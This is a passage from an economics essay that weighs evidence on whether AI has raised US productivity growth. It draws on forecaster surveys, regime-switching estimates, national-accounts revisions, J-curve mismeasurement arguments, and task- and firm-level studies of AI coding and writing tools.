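The forecasters were also late to see the boom end. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* tracks ten-year productivity growth forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey. The median forecast rose to 2.5 percent by 2004, but growth over the next decade was only 1.3 percent. By 2023 the median forecast had fallen to 1.3 percent, just as measured growth picked up, and by early 2026 it was back to 1.8 percent. Under Edge and colleagues'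 rule, three years of growth at about 2.2 percent would have raised an estimate of 1.3 percent to only about 1.6 percent. Forecasters seem to have moved a little faster this time, perhaps because of what they expect from AI.

### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

Kahn and Rich applied their model again, with Alexander Cline, in the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025). Output per hour had grown at a 3.6 percent annual rate in the last three quarters of 2023, but the model still indicated low growth with the data available in August 2024. A data revision that September raised annual growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points for productivity, 0.28 for consumption and 0.35 for pay. With the revised data and one more quarter, the probability of high growth rose to 41 percent. The researchers estimated growth rates for the high- and low-growth states, now 3.0 and 1.3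 percent, from data through 2019 because the pandemic's swings would have distorted the estimates.

The most recent estimates, for the fourth quarter of 2025, come from Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, published in the San Francisco Fed's *Economic Letter* in May 2026. The estimated probability of high growth is 57 percent when the model uses only output per hour and 21 percent when it uses only TFP.

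The 57 percent reading gives little indication of which state the economy is in. The midpoint between the growth rates of Kahn and Rich's two states is 2.1 percent, and output per hour has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. By the updating formula, growth that close to the midpoint barely favours either state. In their 2003 estimates, a quarter picked at random has a 59 percent chance of belonging to the high state. The San Francisco model differs in its details, but a reading of 57 percent still means that recent growth has offset the evidence from the slow 2010s and added little beyond that.

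The TFP figure gives even less support to a change since ChatGPT. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman 2020), which made a similar estimate before the pandemic data arrived, put the probability of high TFP growth at about 25 percent at the end of 2019. Data revisions make the two numbers hard to compare exactly, but the later one is no higher.

The experience of the 1990s makes Abdelrahman and Foerster cautiously optimistic. When they ran the model on data ending in 1997, both probabilities were rising, and the one for output per hour was higher than the one for TFP. Neither was conclusive, even though a boom was under way. They add that forecasters in 1997 were even less certain because they had only unrevised figures.

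This comparison shows that a boom can follow an unclear reading, but not that one usually does, because Abdelrahman and Foerster chose an episode they knew had turned out well. Kahn and Rich's model gave readings above 57 percent in 1977, 1986 and 1992, and no boom followed. To judge how well a 57 percent reading predicts a boom, a researcher would have to run the San Francisco model on the data available at each date and count how often a reading of that size was followed by several years of fast growth. Even that count would be a rough guide, because there have been so few booms since 1947.

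### A high state can still be a level effect

Regime-switching models assume that every high-growth state eventually ends. Matthes and Seitelman describe the switches as a way to capture the idea that a boost like the computer boom will wear off at some point. These models therefore cannot assign a probability to a permanent rise in the growth rate, so even a 100 percent probability of being in the high-growth state would not settle whether AI has a growth effect.

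In these terms, path A in the worked example is a high state that lasts ten years, and the computer boom was one that lasted about eight. Kahn and Rich's 2003 estimates imply that high states last 25 years on average, which would leave output per hour 48 percent above the low-growth path. That average is a poor guide to how long a boom driven by AI would last, because their data contained one long high state, already under way when the series began in 1947, and the first few years of another, which turned out to be short.

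A model with two fixed growth states also cannot represent accelerating growth. Suppose output per hour began to grow by 6 percent a year, with noise as low as in the late 1990s. With Kahn and Rich's two growth rates, the probability of the high state would rise from 10 to 90 percent in a little over a year, even if the model used only output per hour. The model would then forecast growth of about 3 percent, because it has no faster state, and its probability and forecast would look the same as in the 1960s. Anyone using it to watch for explosive growth would need to check the size of the forecast errors as well as the probability.

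The rule that Edge and colleagues fitted to forecasters has no fixed states, so its estimate can keep rising, but it lags far behind. If growth rose by 0.8 points every year, as in the accelerating scenario described earlier, it would be 4 points higher after five years, but the rule's estimate would have risen by only 1.2 points. Real forecasters would presumably abandon the rule before then. They would have less reason to do so if growth accelerated more slowly, and the estimated trend could then stay well below the true one for many years.

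## What the US national accounts show and what they miss

Estimates of trend growth rest on official statistics of hours worked and on the national accounts, which record what a country produces, spends and earns. These figures show American output per hour growing faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s. They also help economists separate gains that should fade from gains that might last. But the accounts leave out much of what firms spend on reorganising around a new technology, which can make measured growth too high or too low.

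### The record and its revisions

According to Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group, output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. Averages over business cycles show a similar gap. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew by 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous cycle, which began at the end of 2007. At the previous cycle's rate, output per hour would now be about 5 percent lower.

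This pace is fast only compared with the 2010s, as the average since 1947 is 2.2 percent. The cycle average also includes the pandemic, when output per hour jumped and then fell back. Syverson thinks that swing was probably mostly spurious, because the pandemic changed which people were at work and how intensively firms used their capacity.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that nonfarm business productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. On 8 December it raised the estimate to 4.9 percent, the highest in six years, because newer data added 1.2 points to output growth and subtracted 0.1 points from growth in hours. An annual rate is about four times the quarter's actual change, so the revision raised the level of output per hour by only 0.3 percent. Growth over the full year rose from the 2.1 percent reported in the bureau's *Nonfarm business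 productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent, and the average since 2019 barely changed. In manufacturing, the same update changed a 0.3 percent gain in productivity to a 0.5 percent loss.

The two estimates for this quarter differ by 1.3 points, which is more than the rise of 0.7 or 0.8 points at issue in the dispute over AI, so neither estimate is much use as evidence.

### Whether AI is in the figures

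The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI's gains had become visible. He noted that output kept growing in 2025 even though a revision cut that year's American job growth from 584,000 to 181,000 (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent that year, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade. He thought the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", but he wanted to see several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend.

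The 403,000 jobs removed by the revision are about a quarter of 1 percent of American employment, so they account for only about a quarter of a point of Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent productivity growth figure. That figure is 1.3 points above the old average, but the gap could be noise, because the quarterly variation described earlier gives a four-quarter average a standard error of 1 to 2 points. Growth over the four quarters to September 2026 was 2.4 percent, so the pace has roughly held.

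Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, took the opposite view in the same month, writing that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He found no sign of it in employment, inflation or productivity figures, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics did see an effect of AI in the information and communication industries, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Those industries sell AI, however, so their growth is weak evidence of how AI affects the firms that buy it.

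The best argument against Brynjolfsson's reading is that growth picked up before AI investment was large. Syverson points out that the timing better fits two changes during the pandemic, when Americans changed jobs more often and started more businesses. He doesn't rule out AI as a later cause. AI investment was large enough by 2025 to stand out in the national totals, and he thinks AI becomes a more plausible driver the longer the pickup lasts.

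AI could therefore have replaced fading causes of growth, keeping the rate near 2.2 percent throughout. Timing alone cannot show whether this happened, but the composition of growth provides some evidence.

### Capital and efficiency in the recent growth

The growth-accounting identity in the first section lumped all capital together. Economists who want to isolate one technology give each type of capital its own term:

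growth of output per hour = TFP growth + *s*₁ × growth of asset 1 per hour + *s*₂ × growth of asset 2 per hour + … + the contribution of a more skilled workforce

Each *s* is the share of national income that the asset earns. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) applies an identity of this kind to the US nonfarm business sector. The table gives the results in percentage points a year. The third row is the difference between the first two and consists mostly of capital deepening.

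| | 2012–17 | 2017–24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 0.8 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| TFP | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Capital deepening and skills | 0.4 | 1.1 | +0.7 |
| Software's contribution to all of the above | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |

More than half of the acceleration came from the third row. How much of the acceleration can last depends on TFP, because in the long run capital grows only as fast as output. Output per hour then grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's share of income. If that share is 60 percent, TFP growth of 0.9 percent supports growth of 1.5 percent in output per hour. At the latest official share, about 53 percent, it supports 1.7 percent. Actual growth was 2.0 percent, so about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points came from skills or from capital growing faster than the economy can sustain. The capital part is transitional growth.

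The same rule gives a sustainable rate of about 0.7 percent for 2012 to 2017, so the underlying rate improved, and by more than the transitional part. But TFP is what remains after economists subtract everything they can measure. It might have risen because of AI, because workers moved to better jobs, or because 2012 to 2017 was an unusually poor starting point. The regime model in the previous section, which uses later data, gives only a 21 percent probability that TFP is in its high-growth state.

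### Software and half of productivity growth

Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI is already visible in the official figures, because software accounts for half of productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 and half of its acceleration. They add two effects, as Oliner and Sichel did for computers:

production effect = software industries' share of output × their TFP growth

use effect = software's share of income × growth of software capital per hour

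Software industries produced 6.3 percent of output and their TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year, which gives a production effect of 0.37 percentage points. Software capital earned 6.9 percent of income and grew by nearly 10 percent a year per hour worked, which gives a use effect of 0.67 percentage points. The two effects add up to about one percentage point a year.

The size of those shares supports their argument that AI could affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did. Between 1760 and 1800, the steam industry's weight in the British economy was only 0.2 percent, so even rapid progress in steam engines could do little to raise total productivity. AI arrives mostly as software, which already has a large weight.

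The calculation is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration, though. It counts all software, including payroll systems and video games. It starts in 2017 because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year, but ChatGPT was available for only about two of the seven years. Software also supplied half of the much slower growth of 2012 to 2017. If AI had changed how software contributes to growth, software's share might have risen, but it did not. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that linking the acceleration to AI would take further research.

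About a third of the use effect, or 0.22 points, comes from software that the software industries themselves use. Adding the production effect brings the total inside those industries to about 0.6 of the one point. The remaining 0.4 or so is spread over the other 94 percent of the economy, and it is where any change in how most people work, whether from AI or other software, would appear. This split probably understates the use of software outside the software industries. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a bank rents software over the internet, statisticians usually record the fee as a running cost, like electricity, and the capital appears in the software company's accounts.

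About half of the use effect comes from research and development on software, which includes the cost of training AI models. The accounts value this research at what firms spend on it, so a failed model adds as much to measured research capital as a successful one that cost the same, and the use effect counts both as contributions to growth. Software's one point is best read as a generous upper limit on what AI software could have added by 2024.

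Bontadini and colleagues also make a forecast, and it is a growth effect. In their model, if TFP in the industries that produce software, research and other knowledge grows permanently faster than TFP elsewhere, then:

extra growth of output per hour = TFP advantage × (those industries' share of output + their capital's share of income ÷ labour's share of income)

Suppose both shares are 10 percent and labour receives 60 percent of income. To add one point to growth, TFP in these industries would then have to grow almost 4 points a year faster than in the rest of the economy, indefinitely. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could add as much as one point in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. They treat these gains as permanent because they assume the industries' lead in TFP growth will last, which seven years of data cannot establish. They also describe the American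 figure as a boost that could continue, so it would mostly keep growth near its recent pace.

### A building boom with imported machines

The largest wave of data-centre construction came after 2024. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that spending on computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. The boom continued in the third quarter of 2026, when computer investment rose at a 37.4 percent rate and software investment at 9.6 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

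As with computers in the 1990s, this kind of capital deepening raises growth only while firms keep adding to their stock of machines. Suppose data-centre equipment earns 1 percent of national income and loses a quarter of its value each year. If firms triple their annual purchases and keep them at that level, the stock grows by 50 percent in the first year, 25 percent in the second and 7 percent in the fifth. Its contribution to productivity growth falls from about half a percentage point in the first year to less than a tenth of a point in the fifth. Output per hour ends up about 1.1 percent higher than it would have been, which is a level effect.

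The exception is a continuing fall in the price of computing. At the 24 percent annual decline mentioned earlier for Nvidia's chips, a constant budget buys about 30 percent more computing power each year. In the same example, that would keep adding about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. This growth would come from progress in making chips and would stop when that progress did.

Imports complicate the effect on GDP, which adds up spending on home-produced goods and services:

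GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

When an American company buys a $1 million server built in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change. This explains much of the confusion about how much AI has contributed to US growth. Fortune (2025) reported Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software, only 4 percent of GDP, accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, but that figure ignores imports. Furman doubted that growth would have been near zero without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. He guessed that this might have offset about half of the lost growth.

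When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted the imports, the contribution of technology investment to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. It was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, or around a fifth of GDP growth over the nine months. *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks (like Nvidia)* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, also estimated nearly a fifth for 2025, and about a third after adding the consumer spending encouraged by gains in technology shares.

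None of these figures measures productivity. Building a data centre takes hours of work as well as adding output, so construction can raise GDP without raising output per hour. An imported server adds nothing to GDP when a company buys it, but it becomes part of the American capital stock, and growth accounting includes its services from then on. The import share shows how much of this year's spending boom stays in the country, but has little bearing on how much the machines will add to output later.

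Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres' later contribution to GDP, through sales of computing, to be large. They estimate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so it pays for itself in about a year if it is always in use. If the new data centres stay full and sell mainly to final users, their annual sales could add about as much to GDP as the spending on building them. But nobody has data on how much goes to final users, and sales to other businesses add to GDP only if those businesses produce more as a result. Once the centres are full and their sales level off, those sales no longer add to GDP growth, even if they remain high.

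### Investment that the accounts leave out

The growth accounting above takes the official figures for output and capital as correct. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a new general-purpose technology makes both wrong, in a predictable order. Using it well takes intangible capital such as trained staff, redesigned work and reorganised departments. Syverson gives the example of a team paid to redesign their company around AI. Statisticians would count an office building the team put up as output, but they count the redesign only as a cost, so measured output is too low.

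Later the error reverses. The new organisation helps to produce goods for years, but statisticians do not count it among the inputs, so the same machines and workers appear more efficient than they are. Measured productivity first falls below the truth and later overshoots it, which gives the J shape. The equation, which Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, also use, is:

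measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = θ × measured TFP growth − θ × (growth of uncounted investment − growth of capital)

θ is uncounted investment as a share of output, where output includes that investment. The first term is small. If θ is 3 percent, measured TFP grows by 1 percent, uncounted investment by 20 percent and capital by 3 percent, the error is 0.03 − 0.51, so measured TFP growth is about half a point too low. If uncounted investment then shrinks by 10 percent a year, the error becomes 0.03 + 0.39, and measured TFP growth is about 0.4 points too high. A large but steady amount of uncounted investment causes almost no error in growth.

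Output per hour has a similar problem. Suppose true output per hour, including the uncounted investment, always grows by 2 percent a year. Over six years, uncounted investment rises from zero to 3 percent of true output, so measured output falls behind true output by half a point a year. Firms then keep reorganising at the same rate for six years and wind the work down over the next six.

| Years | Uncounted investment, share of output | True growth | Measured growth |
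|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | rises from 0 to 3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 7–12 | stays at 3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 13–18 | falls from 3% to 0 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| After 18 | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the official figures, growth would rise twice and stay up for years. By year 18 it would be one percentage point above its starting rate, which would look like a growth effect even though true growth never changed. A regime-switching model would probably identify a high-growth state, and that would be correct for measured output. Measured growth would then fall back as the overstatement ended.

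### How large the hidden investment might be

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for intangibles connected with computer hardware and software, US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level. That is slightly more than the 14 percent that the computer boom added to output per hour. Syverson concludes that measured growth can stay too low for well over a decade.

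Since nobody records this investment, the estimates come from share prices. If investors value a company at more than the cost of its recorded assets, and the excess rises with the software it owns, the method attributes the excess to unrecorded investment that accompanied the software. Bounfour and colleagues applied this approach to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, official figures understated TFP growth for almost the whole period, by as much as 1.6 percentage points in 2019, and software accounted for most of the error. The errors were much smaller in France, Germany and Japan. Britain showed a J-curve in organisational capital, with growth understated by up to 0.8 percentage points and then overstated after 2018. US growth had not yet become overstated when the data ended.

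These estimates have wide margins of error. The peak error from software, 1.4 points, is twice what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for the years after 2006. Bounfour and colleagues estimated each firm's software by multiplying its total assets by an industry average, and they used a Japanese survey to estimate spending on software subscriptions in all five countries. High share prices can also reflect a monopoly or a bubble, which the method would wrongly count as investment. This is a particular concern in the United States, where the largest software companies have dominant positions and very high valuations.

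If the American estimate is even roughly right, growth in the 2010s was stronger than it appeared. An understatement that shrank from 1.6 points to 0.9 would raise measured growth by 0.7 points, which is the entire acceleration since mid-2022, without any improvement in true growth. Growth in the 2020s would then reflect the returns on the previous decade's investment in software and online platforms, and generative AI need not have contributed anything to the acceleration.

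Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" has a related difficulty. In that phase, measured growth exceeds true growth because uncounted investment is growing more slowly than capital. But the method assumes that uncounted investment accompanies visible investment, and visible spending on AI was still growing very fast in late 2026, so AI should currently be lowering measured growth. The fast growth of 2025 might be a harvest from older technology, AI's true gains might be large enough to outweigh the understatement, or the growth might have another cause. A firm that finished reorganising early could be harvesting while others invest, but the visible figures for the whole economy look more like the investment phase than the harvest phase.

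### What would count against the J-curve

The J-curve can explain slow growth as the result of hidden investment and fast growth as the return on that investment. Unless its defenders claim more than that, no productivity figure could refute it. But the J-curve also has quantitative implications, and economists can check some of them now.

The J-curve might hide an ordinary technology boom, but it could not hide explosive growth for long, because uncounted investment would have to become very large. If true growth since mid-2022 has been 3 percent a year while measured growth was 2.2 percent, uncounted investment must have risen by about 0.8 percent of output each year and now be about 3.4 percent of output higher than in 2022. That increase is almost as large as all US investment in information-processing equipment and software in early 2025. It is possible, since reorganising work can cost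 more than the machines, but it is already a strong claim. If true growth had been 7 percent a year, the increase would have had to be about a fifth of output.

Surveys could measure the spending directly. Bontadini and colleagues cite a survey that asked roughly 400 British firms how much time their employees spent developing data, databases and software. The answers implied that investment in data was worth about 10 percent of business output, compared with 4 percent for software. A similar annual survey of training and reorganisation would show whether total spending on them is rising. If it were flat, the national accounts could not be understating growth by much, whatever share prices implied. New international accounting rules will require statisticians to record data as an asset, though countries will take years to apply them.

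Profits provide a rougher check on hidden investment. Firms that spend more and more staff time on uncounted projects record the wages as costs but record no output, which should reduce their profits. Yet profits per unit of output at American non-financial corporations rose by 18.7 percent over the four quarters to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is hard to reconcile with rapidly growing hidden investment, although higher prices or a surge in orders for AI equipment could have masked its effect on profits.

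The most demanding test of the J-curve explanation is the order of events. Firms and industries that reorganised first should have had weak measured productivity before their gains, and firms that never reorganised should have had neither the dip nor the rise. The explanation would be wrong if productivity improved immediately wherever people adopted AI, or improved just as much where they did not. The test needs data on individual firms and industries, since national totals mix early adopters with late ones.

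A forecast would also be more useful with a deadline. If hidden investment levelled off, the understatement would have to end within a few years, and an overstatement would follow as the investment wound down. A forecaster who expects the gains by 2030, for example, could be proved wrong by 2031. Saying only that the gains can take more than a decade is of little use to anyone deciding what to expect from AI.

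### Free products and better ones

GDP also leaves out some of what people gain as consumers. It values goods at their prices, so a free chatbot adds nothing directly, and one that replaces a paid service can lower GDP. Bounfour and colleagues describe GDP-B, an alternative measure proposed by Brynjolfsson and co-workers that would count the benefit to consumers instead. Leaving out free services understates growth only while their value is rising relative to the rest of the economy. If their value rose from zero to 2 percent of output over ten years and stayed there, official growth would miss 0.2 percentage points a year during that decade and nothing afterwards.

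When the price of an AI subscription stays the same but the model behind it improves, statisticians should record a fall in price and a rise in output. Bontadini and colleagues think that current price indexes miss much of this improvement. The error cancels out in sales between businesses, because it understates the seller's output and the buyer's input by the same amount, but it does not cancel out in sales to households, governments and foreigners. If those sales were 1 percent of GDP and the index missed improvement of 30 percent a year, official growth would be 0.3 percentage points too low every year. Unlike the error in the J-curve, this one would not reverse.

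## Evidence from tasks, firms and industries

National figures mix AI's effect with everything else that changed after the pandemic. Researchers can isolate it better by giving AI to some workers but not others and comparing their work. Most of these studies find gains, but nearly all measure how much one tool helps at one time, which is a level effect.

### What an experiment on a task measures

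*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave some of its software developers an AI assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised completed tasks by 26 percent. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent.

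Suppose a developer finishes 10 tasks a week without an AI assistant and 12.6 with it, and still finishes 12.6 a year later using the same assistant. If the assistant reaches another tenth of the profession each year, the profession's output grows faster for ten years, then at its old rate again. Growth would stay higher only if each new generation of tools added a further gain, and a trial of one tool doesn't test whether that happens.

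*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested 13 AI models in one experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did a professional task, such as revising a financial report, that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly gave each person one of the models or none. Experts graded the work out of seven, and a good grade doubled the basic pay of $15. People with a model earned 81 percent more basic pay per minute than people without one, and their average grade was 3.9, compared with 3.3.

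People with newer models also finished sooner, with time per task falling by about 8 percent for each year of model progress. A growth effect needs repeated gains like this, but the estimate is uncertain, and its margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 15 percent a year. The calculation also includes the people without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the 8 percent may reflect the benefit of having any AI at all. But participants could use only a text chat with limited tools, so the trial probably understates what the AI agents of late 2026 can do.

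People did not produce better finished work when they used better models. On analysis and writing tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7. People using those models scored about 4.3, the same as people using the weakest ones. People without AI scored about 3.5, so users of the best models apparently edited good drafts down towards the quality of their own unaided work. A firm that let the models do such tasks alone might get another one-time gain in quality.

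### Much more code, somewhat more software

Faster work on one task raises a firm's output only if the rest of the work keeps up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI coding tools carries through to shipped code. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They didn't use matches from the same year because many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately.

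The first AI coding tools were autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code. Later agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and the newest agents work alone on an assigned task. Demirer and colleagues measured activity in commits, which are saved batches of changes. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases, meaning finished versions of software, rose by only 30 percent.

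The gains shrink at almost every stage. These are the estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each tool:

| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Changes submitted for review | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

These tools were not assigned at random, so developers may have adopted them just when they were about to write more code. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect. For Docker, a non-AI programming tool that may itself be useful, they found a lasting 23 percent rise in commits. The timing of adoption therefore cannot explain most of the rise in commits. The 20 percent rise in releases is less certain, because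 almost all of it comes from users of Anthropic's Claude Code. Their releases rose by 29 percent, while releases by users of GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex barely changed.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. People still have to review, test and release the code, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply that even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people did all the later steps. Autocomplete had already achieved that much. Further gains require AI to take over reviewing and releasing as well, and agents have begun to do some of this work.

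Customers may not use the extra software. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people have limited attention for them. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where most of the benefit might be.

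### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists mostly use Hulten's theorem to turn task results into a national estimate. Under this theorem, a productivity gain in one activity counts in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. It holds for small gains in an economy that uses its resources efficiently. If bookkeeping takes up 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the country can produce as much as before and have 0.2 percent of its resources left over for other uses.

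Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI in a 2024 working paper. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

AI could help with about 20 percent of American tasks. Firms would find it profitable to use AI in 23 percent of those within ten years, a figure from the computer vision research described earlier, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In these tasks, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs, an average from early studies of call-centre work and writing, and labour makes up 57 percent of the total cost. TFP would therefore rise by at most 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

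The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), lowers the limit to 0.66 percent. The limit drops below 0.53 percent after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn because success depends on context and nobody can score it objectively. The early experiments mostly covered easier tasks.

The 23 percent matters more than the other numbers. It comes from one technology at the prices of the time, and AI has since become far cheaper and more capable. Changing it and the saving per task, while keeping Acemoglu's other two numbers, gives these totals over ten years:

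| Labour cost saved per task | Firms use AI in 23% of suitable tasks | Firms use AI in all suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (Acemoglu's figure) | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 45% (the models in Merali's trial) | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| 64% (after five more years of Merali's trend) | 1.7% | 7.2% |

Merali puts the total at about 20 percent, using the same assumptions as the bottom right cell. His figure differs because he multiplies by the increase in output per minute. After five more years of progress, people would work 2.75 times as fast as without AI, which is 175 percent more output per minute but a 64 percent saving in time. The two measures are nearly equal for small gains but differ widely for gains this large. The 20 percent figure would be right if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 2, so that people greatly increased their use of whatever became cheaper. The gain would be 12 percent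 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and about 8 percent if people always needed tasks in fixed proportions.

The same issue determines whether repeated gains add up to a growth effect. Suppose firms have adopted AI in all the suitable tasks, and better models keep cutting the time these tasks take by 8 percent a year. Labour in those tasks originally made up 11 percent of all costs. In the Cobb-Douglas case it keeps that share, so the improvement adds about 0.9 percentage points to growth every year, which is a growth effect. With fixed proportions, the tasks take up a smaller share of costs as they become cheaper. The improvement adds 0.5 points in the first year, 0.2 points in the eleventh and 0.05 points in the thirty-first, and output never rises more than 13 percent above its path without AI. Steady progress in the tools would then produce only a level effect, unless AI also kept spreading to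 new kinds of task.

### The OECD and Penn Wharton estimates

Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, start from almost the same saving per task as Acemoglu and get a much larger total. In the *Supplemental Appendix* to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI*, they review seven task studies. The average gain is 37 percent, or 31 percent without the coding studies, and they assume 30 percent. They consider this cautious, partly because some of the studies report time saved, and someone who needs 40 percent less time per task can do 67 percent more tasks. Converting time saved into output this way raises the average gain to 57 percent.

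According to Cunningham, the OECD team estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over a decade, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per hour. Their 2025 paper on the G7 countries gives 0.4 to 1.3 points for output per hour in the countries most exposed to AI, such as the United States and Britain. In several other G7 countries the gains are up to 50 percent smaller. Since the assumed savings are so similar, the gap with Acemoglu must come mostly from how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms adopt it, and a multiplier, which reflects that when AI makes one industry more efficient, the industries that buy from it also save money.

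The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) falls between the two. It counts about 40 percent of GDP as exposed to AI, roughly twice Acemoglu's share of tasks. Like Acemoglu, the forecasters assume that firms will profitably automate 23 percent of what is exposed. They assume that labour savings will rise from 25 to 40 percent.

| Estimate | Assumed gain or saving per task | Total gain over about ten years | Average per year |
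|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% | 0.15 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 30% | 2.5 to 6% | 0.25 to 0.6 points |
| Merali | 175% | 20% | 1.8 points |

In the Penn Wharton projection, AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points a year in 2032, then fades as adoption saturates, as expected of a level effect. A permanent 0.04 points a year remains because AI shifts activity towards sectors whose productivity was already growing faster. This shift accounts for essentially all of the extra growth between 2055 and 2075, when the projected gain in GDP rises from nearly 3 percent to 3.7 percent.

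The OECD economists expect shifts between sectors to have the opposite effect. In their model, industries where AI helps little can take up a growing share of spending and pull down average productivity growth, an example of Baumol's cost disease. Which model is right depends on whether people respond to cheaper AI-assisted services by spending a larger or smaller share of their income on them. The effect in the Penn Wharton model, 0.04 percentage points a year, would be too small to detect either way.

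All four calculations multiply a saving by a share of the economy to get a fixed total, then spread that total over time. Apart from Penn Wharton's small shift between sectors, nothing in them could produce a lasting rise in the growth rate, whatever the experiments found. They assume a level effect, so a low estimate such as Acemoglu's is not evidence against a growth effect. For the same reason, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek had to add their extra point of annual growth as a separate assumption. Merali notes that his figure might be too low because it leaves out any speeding up of research.

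### Steps and widening gaps

Data on the same firms or workers over several years can show how a gain changes over time as well as its size. In an event study, researchers line up adopters by the date they started using a technology and track the productivity gap between them and similar non-adopters. The gap opens and then stays constant if the technology has a level effect on its users, and keeps widening if it has a growth effect.

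A step can take years to finish, and until then it looks like a widening gap, just as path A looked like path B. But averaging thousands of firms removes most of the noise, so a plateau would be visible soon after it began, and sooner than in national data.

Demirer and colleagues have the best evidence so far on how the effect changes over time, though it covers developers, not firms. They looked separately at people who adopted each tool within three weeks of its release. For autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change, the effect on commits jumped at first and then stayed flat. For Claude Code in 2025, the effect stabilized while Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the best available models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in late November. They conclude that the effect grows because models improve, and that developers' own learning contributes little.

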